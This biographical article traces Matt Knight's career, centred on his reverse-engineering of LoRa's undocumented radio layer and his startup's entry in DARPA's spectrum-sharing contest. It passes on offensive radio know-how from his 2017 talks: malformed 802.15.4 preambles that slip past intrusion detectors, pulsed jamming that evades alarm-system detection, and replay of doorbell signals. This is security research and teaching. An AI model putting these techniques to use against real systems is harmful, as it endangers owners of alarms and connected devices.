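# Matt Knight's career, from wireless security research to head of security at OpenAI

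## Who is Matt Knight, and how did he come to work on radio security?

Matt Knight is an American engineer who led security at OpenAI for about five years. He became known in 2016 for working out the undocumented radio layer of LoRa, a wireless standard for low-power devices, and later co-founded a research startup called Agitator. He joined OpenAI in 2020 as its first security hire and announced his departure on 26 January 2026, as Storyboard18 reported in *OpenAI CISO Matt Knight steps down after over five years* (2026). Before leaving, he had become vice president of security products, the title given in Fordham University's conference talk notice, *The Year of AI*.

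Knight studied at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. His speaker biographies list a Bachelor of Engineering (BE). The fuller ones, such as the Chaos Computer Club's *Matt Knight*, published for its December 2016 congress in Germany, add a concentration in electrical engineering. *Radio Exploitation 101*, which Knight wrote with his colleague Marc Newlin in 2017, lists "BE & BA from Dartmouth". The two are compatible, since Dartmouth's engineering students normally take the BE in addition to a bachelor of arts.

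The college itself provides less confirmation. *People*, the staff and student list of Dartmouth's SuperDARN radar research group, includes a Matt Knight who was a summer intern in 2010 and helped build radars in Oregon. The name is common, but Knight mentioned in his 2016 congress talk, *Decoding the LoRa PHY*, that he had once worked on SuperDARN, so the intern is almost certainly him. The entry gives no degree or graduation year, and his conference biographies also omit the year.

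The internship involved radio engineering. According to Dartmouth SuperDARN, Professor Simon Shepherd built the pair of radars with help from students in the central Oregon desert over the summer and fall of 2010. The radars send radio pulses to the ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere, and measure the frequency shift of the echo to find how fast the charged gas is moving.

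Knight came to security later and, by his own account, "accidentally". He told the story in 2024 on *What's in the SOSS?*, the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast. In his first job after college, he wrote software for wireless networking equipment, and at one point he needed a spectrum analyser, an instrument that shows which radio frequencies are in use and how strongly. Laboratory models are expensive, so he built his own from cheap hardware and GNU Radio, a free toolkit for processing radio signals in software. He kept playing with it and found that he could also record a signal and send it out again, and that many devices accepted the copy as genuine. "That really freaked me out," he said. He began doing security research on nights and weekends.

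### Software-defined radio and the physical layer

In most wireless products, a dedicated chip does all the radio work, and its circuits fix both the frequency and the protocol. A smart-home hub therefore has separate chips for Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, Z-Wave and other protocols. Bastille, the company Knight later worked for, calls this arrangement cost-effective for consumers but wrong for security monitoring. A software-defined radio (SDR) has a general-purpose front end that digitises the radio energy in a band and passes the raw samples to a processor, where a program processes them. With a different program, the same board can receive a different kind of signal or, if it has a transmitter, send one.

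*So You Want to Hack Radios* (Newlin and Knight, 2017) compared dedicated devices with more flexible SDR boards. The dedicated devices were priced at $35 to $200 and handled one protocol very well on little power. The SDR boards started at about $300, were more complex, used more power and were often slower. An SDR board is still the better choice for someone studying a protocol that no available tool supports.

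It gives access to the physical layer (PHY), the lowest layer of a communication system, which turns bits into radio waves and back. The main part of a physical layer is its modulation, the rule that maps bits onto changes in a wave's strength, frequency or phase. Each distinct state that the rule allows is a symbol. In frequency-shift keying, for instance, the transmitter alternates between two frequencies, one for 0 and the other for 1. In on-off keying, a signal means 1 and silence means 0. Addresses, encryption and the message itself belong to higher layers, which receive only the bits that the physical layer delivers.

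That dependence is why security researchers want lower-level access. An ordinary radio chip passes up the packets that meet its checks and drops everything else. A monitoring program that relies on the chip cannot inspect a malformed packet the chip has dropped, and cannot send one to see how another device reacts. Knight made the case in 2016 with two tools his audience used every day: Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, and monitor mode, which lets a Wi-Fi card record traffic meant for other machines. Both exist because somebody looked below the layer they had been given and built them.

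One attack from Knight and Newlin's slides illustrates the problem. It concerns IEEE 802.15.4, the short-range standard underneath Zigbee. A packet opens with a preamble of four zero bytes, which alerts the receiver that data is coming, followed by a byte with the hexadecimal value A7, which marks the end of the preamble. Chip designs differ in how strictly they enforce this format. If an attacker sends three zero bytes instead of four, or inserts an extra byte before the A7, one model of chip may accept the packet while another misses it. The demonstration used one transmitter and two receivers with different chips, and both receivers picked up every packet until the transmitter began to depart from the standard format.

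If the target has the tolerant chip and the intrusion detection system has the strict one, the packet reaches the target but not the detector's software, however good that software is. An attacker can also use the differences between chips to identify which one a device contains. The method fails when all the devices use the same chip, and some chips are not vulnerable. When Knight and Newlin presented the method, they credited its discovery to David Dowd, the consultancy River Loop Security, the researcher Travis Goodspeed and Dartmouth.

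### From consulting to Bastille

Some time before the end of 2015, Knight began doing his nights-and-weekends work for a living. CCC's biography describes him as a former hardware and wireless security consultant who used SDR to "craft custom attacks against embedded devices", meaning the small computers inside other products. Manufacturers ordinarily pay for this kind of work so that an outsider can find a product's weaknesses before an attacker does. He also developed wireless networking products for various customers. The biographies name no clients and give no dates, so it is unclear how long he consulted, or whether he did the product work as a consultant or in the earlier job he described on the podcast.

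In December 2015 he joined Bastille Networks. Bastille (2016) gave its launch year as 2014 and made the marketing claim that it was the first company to detect and mitigate threats from the Internet of Things. Its product was a set of sensors that pick up radio emissions from wireless devices in and around a company's premises, so that the customer knows what is transmitting there. Bob Baxley, its chief engineer, argued in an interview excerpted in Bastille's *Press Coverage 2016 Q4* (2016) that the security problem with connected devices lay more in their radios than in the "things" themselves.

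Knight was a software engineer and security researcher on a small team under Balint Seeber, the director of vulnerability research. The team met weekly to analyze a new protocol or radio technique. The meeting in Knight's first week covered the family of long-range networks that includes LoRa, and LoRa became his own project.

Knight's colleagues made the company's better-known discoveries. In their slides, Newlin and Knight credit Logan Lamb with finding, in 2014, that an attacker could jam the radio link between home alarm sensors and their control panel, trigger false alarms over it, or listen in to learn whether anyone was at home. Newlin discovered MouseJack, a flaw in non-Bluetooth wireless mice and keyboards that let an attacker run commands on the attached computer. According to the same slides, it affected hundreds of millions of devices. He also found a related flaw, KeySniffer.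 Newlin had never gone to college and learned SDR by entering a radio contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, according to *Marc Newlin*, a conference biography published by HITB.

By the summer of 2017 Knight was a senior software engineer at Bastille. Knight and Newlin's listing for the DEF CON hacker conference in July puts him in "Threat Research", and HITB GSEC's *Matt Knight*, for a Singapore conference in August, puts him in "Security Research". These are probably two names for the same team. The Singapore talk, on 25 August, is his last precisely dated appearance as a Bastille employee. *Unified RF Fuzzing Under a Common API* (Knight and Speers, 2018), a set of slides dated 15 March 2018, describes him as an independent engineer and a researcher at River Loop Security, so he left Bastille in the seven months between.

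D'Orsi (2023) reports in *Alumni News* that three Dartmouth alumni, including Ryan Speers, founded River Loop in 2012 to consult outside their day jobs. Knight seems to have had a similar arrangement. According to his biography for Knight and Speers's *Designing and Applying Extensible RF Fuzzing Tools to Expose PHY Layer Vulnerabilities*, another 2018 talk, he led River Loop's radio practice while working as a senior security engineer at Cruise Automation, a maker of self-driving cars. Fuzzing means feeding a system malformed input to find out where it breaks. Fuzzing a radio can reveal the kind of fault that the preamble attack on 802.15.4 exploits.

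On the 2024 podcast, Knight said he had spent "roughly the last decade playing defense". That somewhat overstates it, because although his job at Cruise was defensive, his public research was still about attacking radios in 2018.

### What he taught in 2017

Knight and Newlin toured security conferences in 2017 with two talks for people who understood computer networks but found radio intimidating. In their abstract for the London conference 44CON, preserved in InfoconDB's *So You Want to Hack Radios* (2017), they explained their motive: companies save money by using proprietary wireless protocols, but the security of these protocols is largely untested because few outsiders can access the signal.

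*Radio Exploitation 101* argued that manufacturers who had counted on nobody being able to listen to their radio signals were losing their main defence. In the 1990s a device for capturing traffic on a wired network cost more than $8,000, but in 1998 a free program, later renamed Wireshark, did the same job. A similar change came to radio some years later. Early SDRs cost well over $100,000, but by 2012 an $8 USB stick with free software could receive a wide range of signals.

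Knight and Newlin then sorted wireless attacks into classes in the talk. The ratings below are their own judgements as practitioners and are not based on measurements.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Wired counterpart | Complexity | Ease of mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sniffing | Records traffic off the air | "Unique" | Easy | Hard |
| Wardriving | Moves through an area to find networks | Port scanning | Easy | Hard |
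| Replay | Records a valid transmission and sends it again | Same | Easy | Moderate |
| Jamming | Transmits noise or conflicting traffic on the channel | Denial of service | Easy | Hard |
| Link-layer congestion | Exploits the rules for sharing a channel to keep others off it | "Unique" | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evil twin | Impersonates a legitimate network | ARP spoofing (posing as another machine on a local network) | Hard | Moderate |
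| Firmware attack | Installs malicious firmware through the update mechanism | Malware | Hard | Moderate |
| Physical-layer abuse | Sends signals that break the standard | Same | Hard | Hard |

The talk oddly lists sniffing as unique to radio, even though it opens with wired packet sniffers. Presumably this is because a radio eavesdropper needs no connection to the network.

Knight and Newlin treated jamming most carefully because its simplest form has weaknesses. They used the example of a Honeywell home security system that operates at 345 MHz. Broadband noise on that frequency blocks the sensors, but the system detects the jamming after several seconds. Their solution was to pulse the noise. Many radios check whether the channel is clear before transmitting, and a designer can reuse those checks to detect jamming. A jammer that switches on and off quickly enough avoids detection by transmitting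 between checks. Knight had done this against 802.15.4 equipment and knew of no public example.

The other weakness of jamming is that it also blocks the operator's own reception. Reflexive jamming avoids this by listening until a packet begins, then transmitting just long enough to corrupt the packet, or only the checksum at its end, so that the receiver discards the packet. The slides cite existing work on this, including RollJam, a device by the researcher Samy Kamkar.

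*So You Want to Hack Radios* was about a different task, working out how an unfamiliar signal carries data. Newlin and Knight reduced it to five steps, with a preliminary one they numbered zero:

0. Search public documents for clues.
1. Characterise the channel: its centre frequency, its width, and whether it hops between frequencies.
2. Identify the modulation.
3. Determine the symbol rate, meaning how often the signal can change state.
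4. Synchronise, by finding the preamble and the marker that ends it.
5. Extract the symbols and turn them into data.

Newlin and Knight worked through the steps on Z-Wave, a home automation protocol. For step zero, they used the test reports that the Federal Communications Commission, the US radio regulator, publishes on devices that transmit. The reports listed a frequency of 908.42 MHz, frequency-shift keying and a data rate of 9,600 bits per second, which answered the first three steps. They then checked these answers against a recording and found that the symbols were arriving at twice the expected rate.

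The explanation was Manchester encoding, which sends each 0 as the pair 01 and each 1 as the pair 10. No more than two identical symbols can occur in a row, and the frequent changes help a receiver keep time. The encoding uses two symbols for every bit, so 9,600 bits per second require 19,200 symbols per second. Once the encoding was known, a GNU Radio program could produce the stream of symbols, and a short script could find the start of each packet and decode it.

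The same procedure worked on a wireless doorbell. Its packets were 13 bits long, with one start bit, eight bits to identify the button and four to choose the tone. Nothing in that format changes between presses, so it would not stop a replay.

The third example, an HP wireless keyboard, took more patience. Its USB receiver transmitted every 8 milliseconds whether or not anyone was typing, and the keyboard's packets followed 2 milliseconds later. Newlin and Knight converted the recording to text, used ordinary command-line tools to search for the repetitive bytes typical of a preamble, and counted which patterns were most common. After setting aside the receiver's packets and lining up the rest, they could pick out the fields by eye: preamble, address, sequence number, frame type, keystroke and checksum.

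## How did he work out LoRa's undocumented radio layer?

LoRa was harder to reverse-engineer than the doorbell and keyboard in Knight's 2017 talks. A LoRa transmitter transforms its data several times before sending it, and Semtech, the chipmaker that owns the technology, had not published a specification for the process. Its chips took a message and a few settings and transformed the data internally, so Knight had to infer the missing steps from the radio signal.

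### What was public in 2016

LoRaWAN, the network protocol that runs on top of LoRa, had been public since January 2015, and its specification mentioned a few properties of the radio signal. One of Semtech's application notes for its chips gave an overview of the modulation, and another included source code for whitening, one of the transformations. The most useful document was a European patent application by Olivier Seller and Nicolas Sornin, which described a radio system very similar to LoRa.

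When Knight started, Bertrik Sikken already kept a wiki page of observations about the LoRa signal, and John Greb had written a partial decoder for the program rtl-sdrangelove. Knight wrote in *Reverse Engineering the LoRa PHY* (2016), an article for the hacker journal PoC||GTFO, that neither was enough to decode a packet.

In December 2015 Knight and his colleagues searched several American cities for a LoRa signal without success. Some weeks later, at a meetup in Cambridge, Massachusetts, he came across Senet, a company that monitored heating-oil tanks over LoRa. One of its marketing videos briefly showed a coverage map, on which Knight recognised Portsmouth, New Hampshire. He drove there with his radio and recorded his first LoRa packets from a hotel car park.

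He did not know what those packets contained, so he needed his own transmitter for the analysis. He used a Microchip RN2903, a USB device with a Semtech LoRa radio. It normally ran LoRaWAN, but Knight could suspend the protocol and send any payload without addresses or encryption. He received the signal on an Ettus B210 software-defined radio and processed it with GNU Radio and Python. Knight told the Chaos Communication Congress that the work took about four weeks, more or less full time.

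### How a chirp carries data

Two settings govern the modulation. The bandwidth (BW) is the width of the channel, which is 125, 250 or 500 kHz in the United States. The spreading factor (SF) is the number of bits in each symbol, usually 7 to 12. There are 2^SF possible symbols, and each is a chirp with a different starting frequency. The frequency climbs steadily to the top of the channel, jumps to the bottom and keeps climbing until it is back where it began. Each symbol lasts 2^SF / BW seconds.

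At SF 8 and 125 kHz, LoRa has 256 possible symbols, with starting frequencies about 488 Hz apart. Each symbol lasts 256 / 125,000 seconds, or 2.048 milliseconds. Symbol 64, for instance, starts a quarter of the way up the channel, reaches the top after 1.536 milliseconds, then climbs from the bottom to its starting frequency in the remaining 0.512 milliseconds.

The transmitter sends about 488 of these symbols a second, each carrying eight bits, for a raw rate of about 3,906 bits per second. The lightest error correction adds one check bit to every four data bits, so four fifths of the raw rate, or 3,125 bits per second, is left for data. Trend Micro lists the same figure for this setting. A higher spreading factor makes the signal slower but easier to pick out of noise. At SF 12, the raw rate on the same channel is about 366 bits per second.

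The conference paper *Decoding LoRa* (Knight and Seeber, 2016) defines the "chirp rate" as the speed at which the frequency changes, but gives it as BW / 2^SF, which is the number of chirps per second. The frequency changes at BW² / 2^SF, or about 61 MHz per second in the example. Knight and Seeber's receiver worked, so the error was presumably only in the text.

### Reading the symbols

The standard tool for measuring frequency is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies and gives the strength of each in a numbered bin. A chirp passes through every frequency in the channel, so its energy would spread across all the bins. Knight therefore "de-chirped" the signal first, multiplying it by a chirp that ran in the opposite direction. Multiplying the two signals adds their frequencies, so the rise of one cancels the fall of the other and leaves a constant tone.

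The algebra is short. Let N = 2^SF, and suppose the receiver takes N samples per symbol, numbered n = 0 to N − 1. In the notation of Tapparel, Afisiadis and colleagues (2020), in *An Open-Source LoRa Physical Layer Prototype on GNU Radio*, symbol s is

xₛ[n] = exp(2πj(n²/2N + (s/N − ½)n)).

The n² term produces the sweep, and s sets the starting frequency. The opposite chirp, the complex conjugate of symbol 0, has the same n² term with its sign reversed. Multiplying the symbol by this chirp leaves exp(2πj·sn/N), a tone that completes exactly s cycles during the symbol. A Fourier transform with N bins puts all the tone's energy in bin s, so the strongest bin's number is the symbol's value.

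Knight's receiver applied this measurement to a packet in four steps:

1. **Find the preamble.** A packet opens with a run of identical rising chirps. Once de-chirped, they all fall in the same bin, so several transforms in a row with the same strongest bin indicate a preamble.
2. **Synchronise.** Two and a quarter falling chirps mark the end of the preamble. If the receiver's time window straddles two symbols, the transform shows two peaks and the reading is ambiguous. Knight overlapped the windows here, processing each sample several times, to find the boundary more precisely.
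3. **Measure the payload.** With the boundary known, one de-chirped transform per symbol is enough.
4. **Remove the offset.** The receiver's chirp is not perfectly aligned with the transmitter's, which shifts every reading by the same amount. The preamble represents symbol 0, so the receiver subtracts its bin number from each reading, wrapping around at 2^SF.

Knight wrote that this half of the work "proved to not be too difficult" and credited advice from Balint Seeber, who led his team at Bastille.

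### The four encoding stages

The symbol values still had to be decoded. From the patent application, Knight expected the transmitter to process a message in this order:

1. **Hamming error correction** adds one to four parity bits to every four data bits, forming a codeword. With three or four parity bits, a receiver can repair one wrong bit per codeword. With fewer, it can only detect an error.
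2. **Interleaving** spreads the bits of each codeword over several symbols. A burst of interference that ruins one symbol then damages one bit in each of many codewords, which the Hamming code can repair.
3. **Whitening** combines the data with a fixed pseudorandom sequence by exclusive or (XOR), an operation that gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Like Manchester encoding, this breaks up long runs of identical bits. Applying the same sequence again restores the data.
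4. **Gray indexing** assigns bits to symbols so that neighbouring symbols differ by a single bit. A receiver that picks the bin next to the right one then gets only one bit wrong.

He first built a decoder from Semtech's documents and sent himself a known message, but the output looked nothing like it. He then tried every combination of the published algorithms, and none worked. He could not tell which stages were wrong because several were in doubt at once.

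Knight chose payloads that certain stages of LoRa's encoding would leave unchanged. He assumed that LoRa used Hamming codes and that the interleaver moved bits around without changing them. He also chose SF 8 with four parity bits, so that a symbol and a codeword were both eight bits long. In this code, 14 of the 16 possible codewords contain four 1s and four 0s. The other two are 00000000, which encodes 0000, and 11111111, which encodes 1111.

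An all-zero payload comes out of the Hamming stage as zeros, and the interleaver only rearranges them. The whitening stage then XORs these zeros with its sequence. XORing a bit with 0 leaves it unchanged, so the output is the whitening sequence itself.

Knight still had to work out the Gray indexing step before he could recover the whitening sequence. "Gray indexing" could mean standard Gray coding or its inverse, or Semtech might have left the stage out. He tested these three options against the three whitening algorithms in Semtech's application note. None of the nine combinations came close to working, so he abandoned the published algorithms and used the sequence he had recorded. To settle the Gray question, he sent a payload of 1s and decoded it under each option, and only the inverse gave the right answer.

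The interleaver was the hardest part. Knight sent eight payloads, each made of seven hexadecimal 0s and one F, and moved the F along one place each time. F is 1111 in binary, which makes its codeword eight 1s, so each packet showed where one codeword's bits ended up. In a grid, the bits ran along diagonals, with the top two reversed.

He still needed the order of the bits within a codeword. To find it, he sent the hexadecimal string DEADBEEF, read out the diagonals and reversed them. In six of the eight codewords, the last four bits then matched the data he had sent. The codewords also contained the parity bits, in a nonstandard order. Once he had identified them, he used the Hamming code to correct four damaged bits and recover the whole string. The first D, for instance, had arrived as 0101 and became 1101.

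Knight told the congress that the documents were wrong about three of the four stages they described, and in the article he called them "lies". That is too harsh, because the whitening note was for a family of chips that also support older modulations such as frequency-shift keying, and its algorithms may have been meant for those. Later researchers also found that the real interleaver was closer to the patent's than Knight had thought.

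### The release of gr-lora

Knight presented the analysis at DEF CON's wireless village in 2016, and then at the GNU Radio Conference that September with working software called gr-lora. Its public repository dates from 16 September. He announced the software on the GNU Radio mailing list the week after the conference and invited contributions.

Seeber co-wrote the conference paper, but it attributes the signal analysis to "the author", in the singular, and Knight alone wrote the longer article. Knight thanked Seeber at the congress as "an incredible resource". Most likely, Knight did the analysis with Seeber's guidance.

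The software could send and receive. It kept modulation and encoding in separate blocks, so a user could replace one without changing the other. The first release supported only SF 8 with four parity bits. It could not verify the checksums or interpret the packet header, which gives the payload's length and coding. Knight and Seeber warned that the whitening sequence they had recorded over the air was error-prone, and recommended repeating the measurement through a cable.

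Knight published a large update to gr-lora about two hours before his congress talk in December. On stage, he sent a poem from a small Adafruit board with a LoRa chip and received it with gr-lora. The project notes in BastilleResearch's *gr-lora* (2016) list support for spreading factors from 6 to 12 and all four levels of error correction, but not yet for checksums. The last recorded change to the code was in January 2020.

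Hackaday reported in November 2016 that LoRa was now "open to everyone", though this was truer of the technical details than of the legal rights. When someone at the congress asked whether the mismatch with the patent made LoRa patent-free, Knight said he was not a lawyer but was almost certain the patent still covered it.

### What it meant for LoRaWAN's security

Decoding the signal did not break LoRaWAN's encryption. LoRaWAN encrypts a message before passing it to the radio layer, so someone who captures the packet with gr-lora gets an encrypted payload. Knight explained that the protocol has two keys, one covering the link from the device to the network's server and the other covering the whole path from the device to the customer's application. He did not attack either key, and his test transmitter had encryption switched off. He opened the talk by saying that it contained no "zero days",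 meaning previously unknown security flaws.

LoRa's radio layer has no security of its own, as Trend Micro points out, so developers who use it without LoRaWAN must add their own protection. Otherwise, anyone with a suitable receiver can read the messages.

Other researchers later found weaknesses in LoRaWAN. Trend Micro describes one in version 1.0, where resetting a message counter while keeping the same keys can expose encrypted traffic. That flaw is in how the protocol manages keys and counters, not in the radio encoding. With gr-lora, security researchers could now examine LoRa's physical layer for faults like the preamble weakness in 802.15.4.

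### Priority and later corrections

Knight was probably the first to publish an analysis that made it possible to decode signals from commercial LoRa hardware. Greb's decoder was earlier but incomplete. Josh Blum's LoRa-SDR, which appeared after Knight first presented his findings, demodulated the signal correctly but decoded it according to Semtech's documents, so it could communicate only with itself. Meanwhile, Pieter Robyns, a researcher at Hasselt University in Belgium, was writing another GNU Radio decoder, also called gr-lora. Knight could not get an early version to work, but by December 2016 he thought the decoder looked "pretty solid".

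In 2018, Robyns, Quax and colleagues made a competing claim in *A Multi-Channel Software Decoder for the LoRa Modulation Scheme*, announcing "the first detailed and complete description" of the physical layer. Yet their survey of earlier work credits Knight with "a first complete analysis". They reconciled the two by arguing that he had made three mistakes: he removed the whitening before undoing the interleaving, he assumed the header was whitened, and he described the wrong interleaving pattern.

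Later work largely supports them. Robyns and colleagues found that LoRa uses the patent's diagonal interleaver, but in the opposite direction from the one the patent describes. *Design and Implementation of LoRa Physical Layer in GNU Radio* (Tapparel and Burg, 2024) also describes a simple diagonal pattern. Knight's mistake about the header probably explains why he made so little progress with it. He was waiting for hardware that could switch the header off so that he could recover its whitening sequence, but the header had no whitening sequence.

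Knight's decoder worked even though it had the order of the stages wrong. Tapparel and colleagues found that, when there is a single parity bit, the transmitter calculates it from whitened data, so whitening must come before error-correction coding. Robyns and colleagues didn't have the order quite right either, since they removed the whitening before the Hamming decoding rather than after it.

Knight's method still worked because Hamming coding and interleaving are both linear, meaning that applying them to the XOR of two inputs gives the XOR of the two separate results. If E is the two steps combined, d is the data and w is the whitening sequence, the transmitter produces E(d XOR w), which equals E(d) XOR E(w). When d is all zeros, only E(w) remains, so Knight had recorded the encoded whitening sequence. XORing it with any later packet left E(d), which he could decode.

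E depends on the spreading factor and the number of parity bits, so each combination of settings needs its own recording. De Omena Simas, Riviello and Garello identified this limitation in both Knight's and Robyns's approaches in *Software-Defined Radio Implementation of a LoRa Transceiver* (2024). They traced the underlying sequence to an eight-bit shift register, a simple circuit that generates the same sequence whatever the settings.

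The Belgian description was also incomplete. In August 2017, Robyns, Quax and colleagues declared LoRa "fully reverse engineered" in *gr-lora*, but still listed header and payload checksums as unsupported. De Omena Simas and colleagues later supplied the formulas for both. Robyns's decoder supported far more settings than Knight's first release, and in the 2018 tests it handled every combination on two of three commercial transceivers. On the third, it failed only at spreading factors 11 and 12, where the device departed from Semtech's specification.

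Noise was a bigger problem. Robyns's receiver needed a signal about 100 times as strong as the noise to decode every packet, whereas LoRa chips can receive signals weaker than the noise. Tapparel and colleagues blamed the basic design of the early software receivers, which did not correct for small timing and frequency differences between transmitter and receiver. Their 2020 receiver made those corrections and worked with very weak signals.

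*Open-Source LoRa PHY for Medium-Range IoT*, a 2026 paper by Rösler, Zubow and Dressler of TU Berlin, credits Knight and Seeber with the first open-source GNU Radio implementation of a LoRa receiver. Robyns's code may have been online first, since Knight and Seeber cite it in their own conference paper. The credit is fair if it means the first receiver that could decode signals from real hardware, although the evidence that Robyns's early version could not comes from Knight's own attempt to use it.

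Rösler and colleagues extended the work to SF 5 and 6, which are faster settings for shorter distances. They found three differences from the higher spreading factors: new values for two synchronisation symbols, two extra symbols for fine timing, and a change to the header. The encoded header is 40 bits long and has to fit into eight symbols. At higher spreading factors, LoRa makes the header more robust by using two fewer bits per symbol than the spreading factor allows. At SF 5 that would leave room for only 24 bits, so the transmitter uses all five bits per symbol, which gives exactly 40. Tapparel and Burg had already included both settings in their 2024 description and explained the header change, although Rösler and colleagues wrote that no existing open-source implementation supported SF 5 and 6.

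## What did his startup do in DARPA's radio contest?

Knight's startup, Agitator LLC, competed in DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge (SC2), a contest held from 2016 to 2019 for radio networks that share frequencies without human planning. Agitator's team, How Make Radio, was one of ten finalists but did not finish in the top five.

Little about the company is public. Knight's biography from the National Cryptologic Foundation says it focused on cybersecurity and radio-frequency research, and Black Hat's *Matthew Knight* (2024) calls it a cybersecurity research and development startup. Neither biography names a co-founder, a product or a founding date. The company existed by September 2019, when DARPA listed it among the finalists. The team had probably formed by April 2018, the deadline for new entrants to qualify.

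### The problem with assigned frequencies

Regulators usually give each user of the radio spectrum a fixed band. An exclusive licence prevents interference, but Embedded Intelligence Research's *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020), the final report of the rival team Zylinium, points out that licensees rarely use their spectrum all the time. Unlicensed bands are open to everyone, which makes them too unpredictable for some services. When DARPA (2016) launched SC2, it called advance allocation "intrinsically inefficient" and proposed that radios use machine learning to decide together how to share the spectrum.

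The aim was to respond to changes in demand within seconds. *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing*, a set of slides by Shea, a leader of the winning team, compares this with the Citizens Broadband Radio Service, a US band where the central system that coordinates users takes about a day to respond.

The DARPA Spectrum Challenge, which preceded SC2, introduced Marc Newlin to software-defined radio, and he entered it alone as Team Wasabi, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Radio Wrestlers Fight It Out at the DARPA Spectrum Challenge*. Fifteen teams took part in its final in March 2014, and the winners shared $150,000, according to DARPA's *Spectrum Challenge Final Event*. Radios in that contest had to operate without coordinating directly, whereas SC2 gave them a way to exchange information.

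### How a match worked

Matches took place in Colosseum, a testbed that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built in a server room in Maryland. It had 128 software-defined radios, each with its own computer (Coleman, McKeever and colleagues, 2019, *Overview of the Colosseum*). The radios sent their signals through a channel emulator instead of the air, and the emulator changed each signal as distance, buildings and movement would have. Each radio had two channels, so the emulator simulated 256 × 256, or 65,536, links. Teams submitted their software in advance and could not intervene during a match.

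One scenario the software had to handle was called Alleys of Austin. *Colosseum* (2021) describes five squads moving through the city's streets, each with nine people on foot and a drone circling above them. Each team ran the ten radios of one squad, and all five squads shared 20 MHz of spectrum. The radios carried only voice traffic for the first five minutes, then images and video as well, and much more of all three in the last five minutes.

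Colosseum fed this traffic to the radios as separate streams of data, or flows. Each flow had a point value and its own requirements, such as a minimum speed and a maximum delay. For a file transfer, 90% of the packets had to arrive before a deadline. Some scenarios included older radio systems the teams had to avoid disturbing, or jammers they had to work around.

One radio in each network served as a gateway, with a wired connection to the other teams' gateways. The networks used this link to exchange messages in a common format, the Collaborative Intelligent Radio Network (CIRN) Interaction Language, or CIL. They reported where their radios were, which frequencies they were using and how well they were doing. They also announced the times and frequencies of planned transmissions. An announcement could include a transmitter's position and power, so that a network far enough away could use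 the same frequency at the same time.

DARPA never measured how much these announcements helped, because Colosseum had no way to switch CIL off. In *SC2 CIL*, Stojadinovic, de Figueiredo and colleagues tested a simplified version with pairs of radios choosing at random among 32 channels. If N other pairs had announced the same channel, a pair transmitted with probability 1/(N + 1) and otherwise stayed silent. Announcements raised total throughput by about 5% of the theoretical maximum with 8 pairs, and by more than 12% with 40. The benefit in SC2 may have been larger, because competitors' radios could move to an empty channel, which the pairs in this test never did.

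### The scoring rule

DARPA scored each match second by second. A flow started to earn points only after the network had met that flow's requirements for a set number of consecutive seconds, and a single failure restarted the count. A network's own score for each second was the sum of the points from its successful flows.

The match score also depended on the other networks. Let sᵢ be network i's own score in a given second, and let T be the threshold, taken here as the same for everyone. The match score mᵢ was then:

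- mᵢ = sᵢ, if every network scored at least T
- mᵢ = the lowest of all the networks' own scores, if any network scored less than T

Suppose T is 20 and network A can either take most of the band or give some of it up. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Network | Own score if A takes most of the band | Match score | Own score if A gives some up | Match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 8 | 30 | 30 |
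| B | 24 | 8 | 26 | 26 |
| C | 22 | 8 | 25 | 25 |
| D | 21 | 8 | 24 | 24 |
| E | 8 | 8 | 21 | 21 |

If A takes most of the band, it delivers far more traffic, but E scores only 8, which becomes everyone's score. Over a five-minute stage, A would earn 2,400 points this way and 9,000 by sharing. If A shared slightly less of the band and E scored only 19, all five would score 19.

When a network was selfish, every team in its match received the same low score, so it fell behind only the teams playing in other matches. In the elimination rounds, DARPA added up each team's scores over many matches with different opponents, so a team that repeatedly lowered the score in its matches risked being knocked out.

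That changed in the last round of the final. The five remaining teams all played in every match, and their points depended on their rank within each match. A team that jammed everyone else would at worst cause a draw. Embedded Intelligence Research concluded that this gave teams much more reason to be aggressive, and that Zylinium came third mainly because it realised too late how aggressive the others would be.

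The runner-up, Vanderbilt University's MarmotE, pulled back while other teams were below the threshold and used full power and all available spectrum once they were above it. Miklos Maroti, who designed most of its radio, described this strategy in Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt team wins $1M in DARPA spectrum challenge finale* (2019).

The winner, the University of Florida's GatorWings, had similar rules. Bowyer, Greene and colleagues describe its rules for a match with two opponents in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Cooperative/Competitive Dynamic Spectrum Access*. If both opponents were below the threshold and well behind, GatorWings cut its number of channels sharply. If every network was above the threshold and an opponent reported a higher score, GatorWings took more channels. It did not always have its opponents' true scores, because a network above the threshold was allowed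 to report the threshold instead.

GatorWings also trained a program to choose channels by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the rewards its actions bring. DARPA credited this technique when it announced the win. But according to Shea's slides, opponents changed their strategies so quickly in the last few weeks that the trained program could not keep up, and the team went back to its hand-written rules. Shea co-led the team, so his version is more likely to be right.

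### How Make Radio's results

In the first preliminary event, in December 2017, nineteen teams played 475 matches, each with up to three networks of five radios. The ten best teams received $750,000 each. DARPA (2017) named those ten, and How Make Radio was not among them. It may have been one of the other nine teams, or it may have joined after the event.

How Make Radio must have taken part in the second preliminary event, on 12 December 2018, because all the finalists came from the 15 teams that competed there. The matches were larger than before, with up to five networks of ten radios. Each team played 105 matches, according to DARPA (2018). Two rounds reduced the field from 15 teams to 12 and then to eight.

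DARPA tested whether the last eight teams did better by sharing spectrum than with fixed allocations. Hill (2018) reported from the event in *Jammers, wildfires and malls* that a team first played with 5 MHz of assigned spectrum to set a baseline. DARPA then removed the boundaries, and the team had to beat its baseline while the four other networks in the match beat theirs. Each team had five attempts. Six teams passed and won $750,000 each. How Make Radio was not one of them, and the published results do not show whether it reached the last eight.

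The startup may have won a smaller prize soon afterwards. Four more teams passed the test and received half-prizes, according to DARPA (2019), which did not name them. Coleman and colleagues put the event's total prize money at $6 million, exactly enough for six full prizes and four half-prizes of $375,000. All six full-prize winners later reached the final, as did four other teams: How Make Radio, Andersons, Dragon Radio and Sodium-24. These four may well be the half-prize winners, but DARPA chose the finalists through a separate play-in round that began on 4 September 2019, so the matching numbers could be a coincidence.

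DARPA announced the ten finalists on 10 September, listing "How Make Radio – Agitator LLC". For the final, on 23 October, it moved Colosseum to the Mobile World Congress trade show in Los Angeles. There were five elimination rounds, each with its own scenario:

1. Soldiers sweep the streets of Austin.
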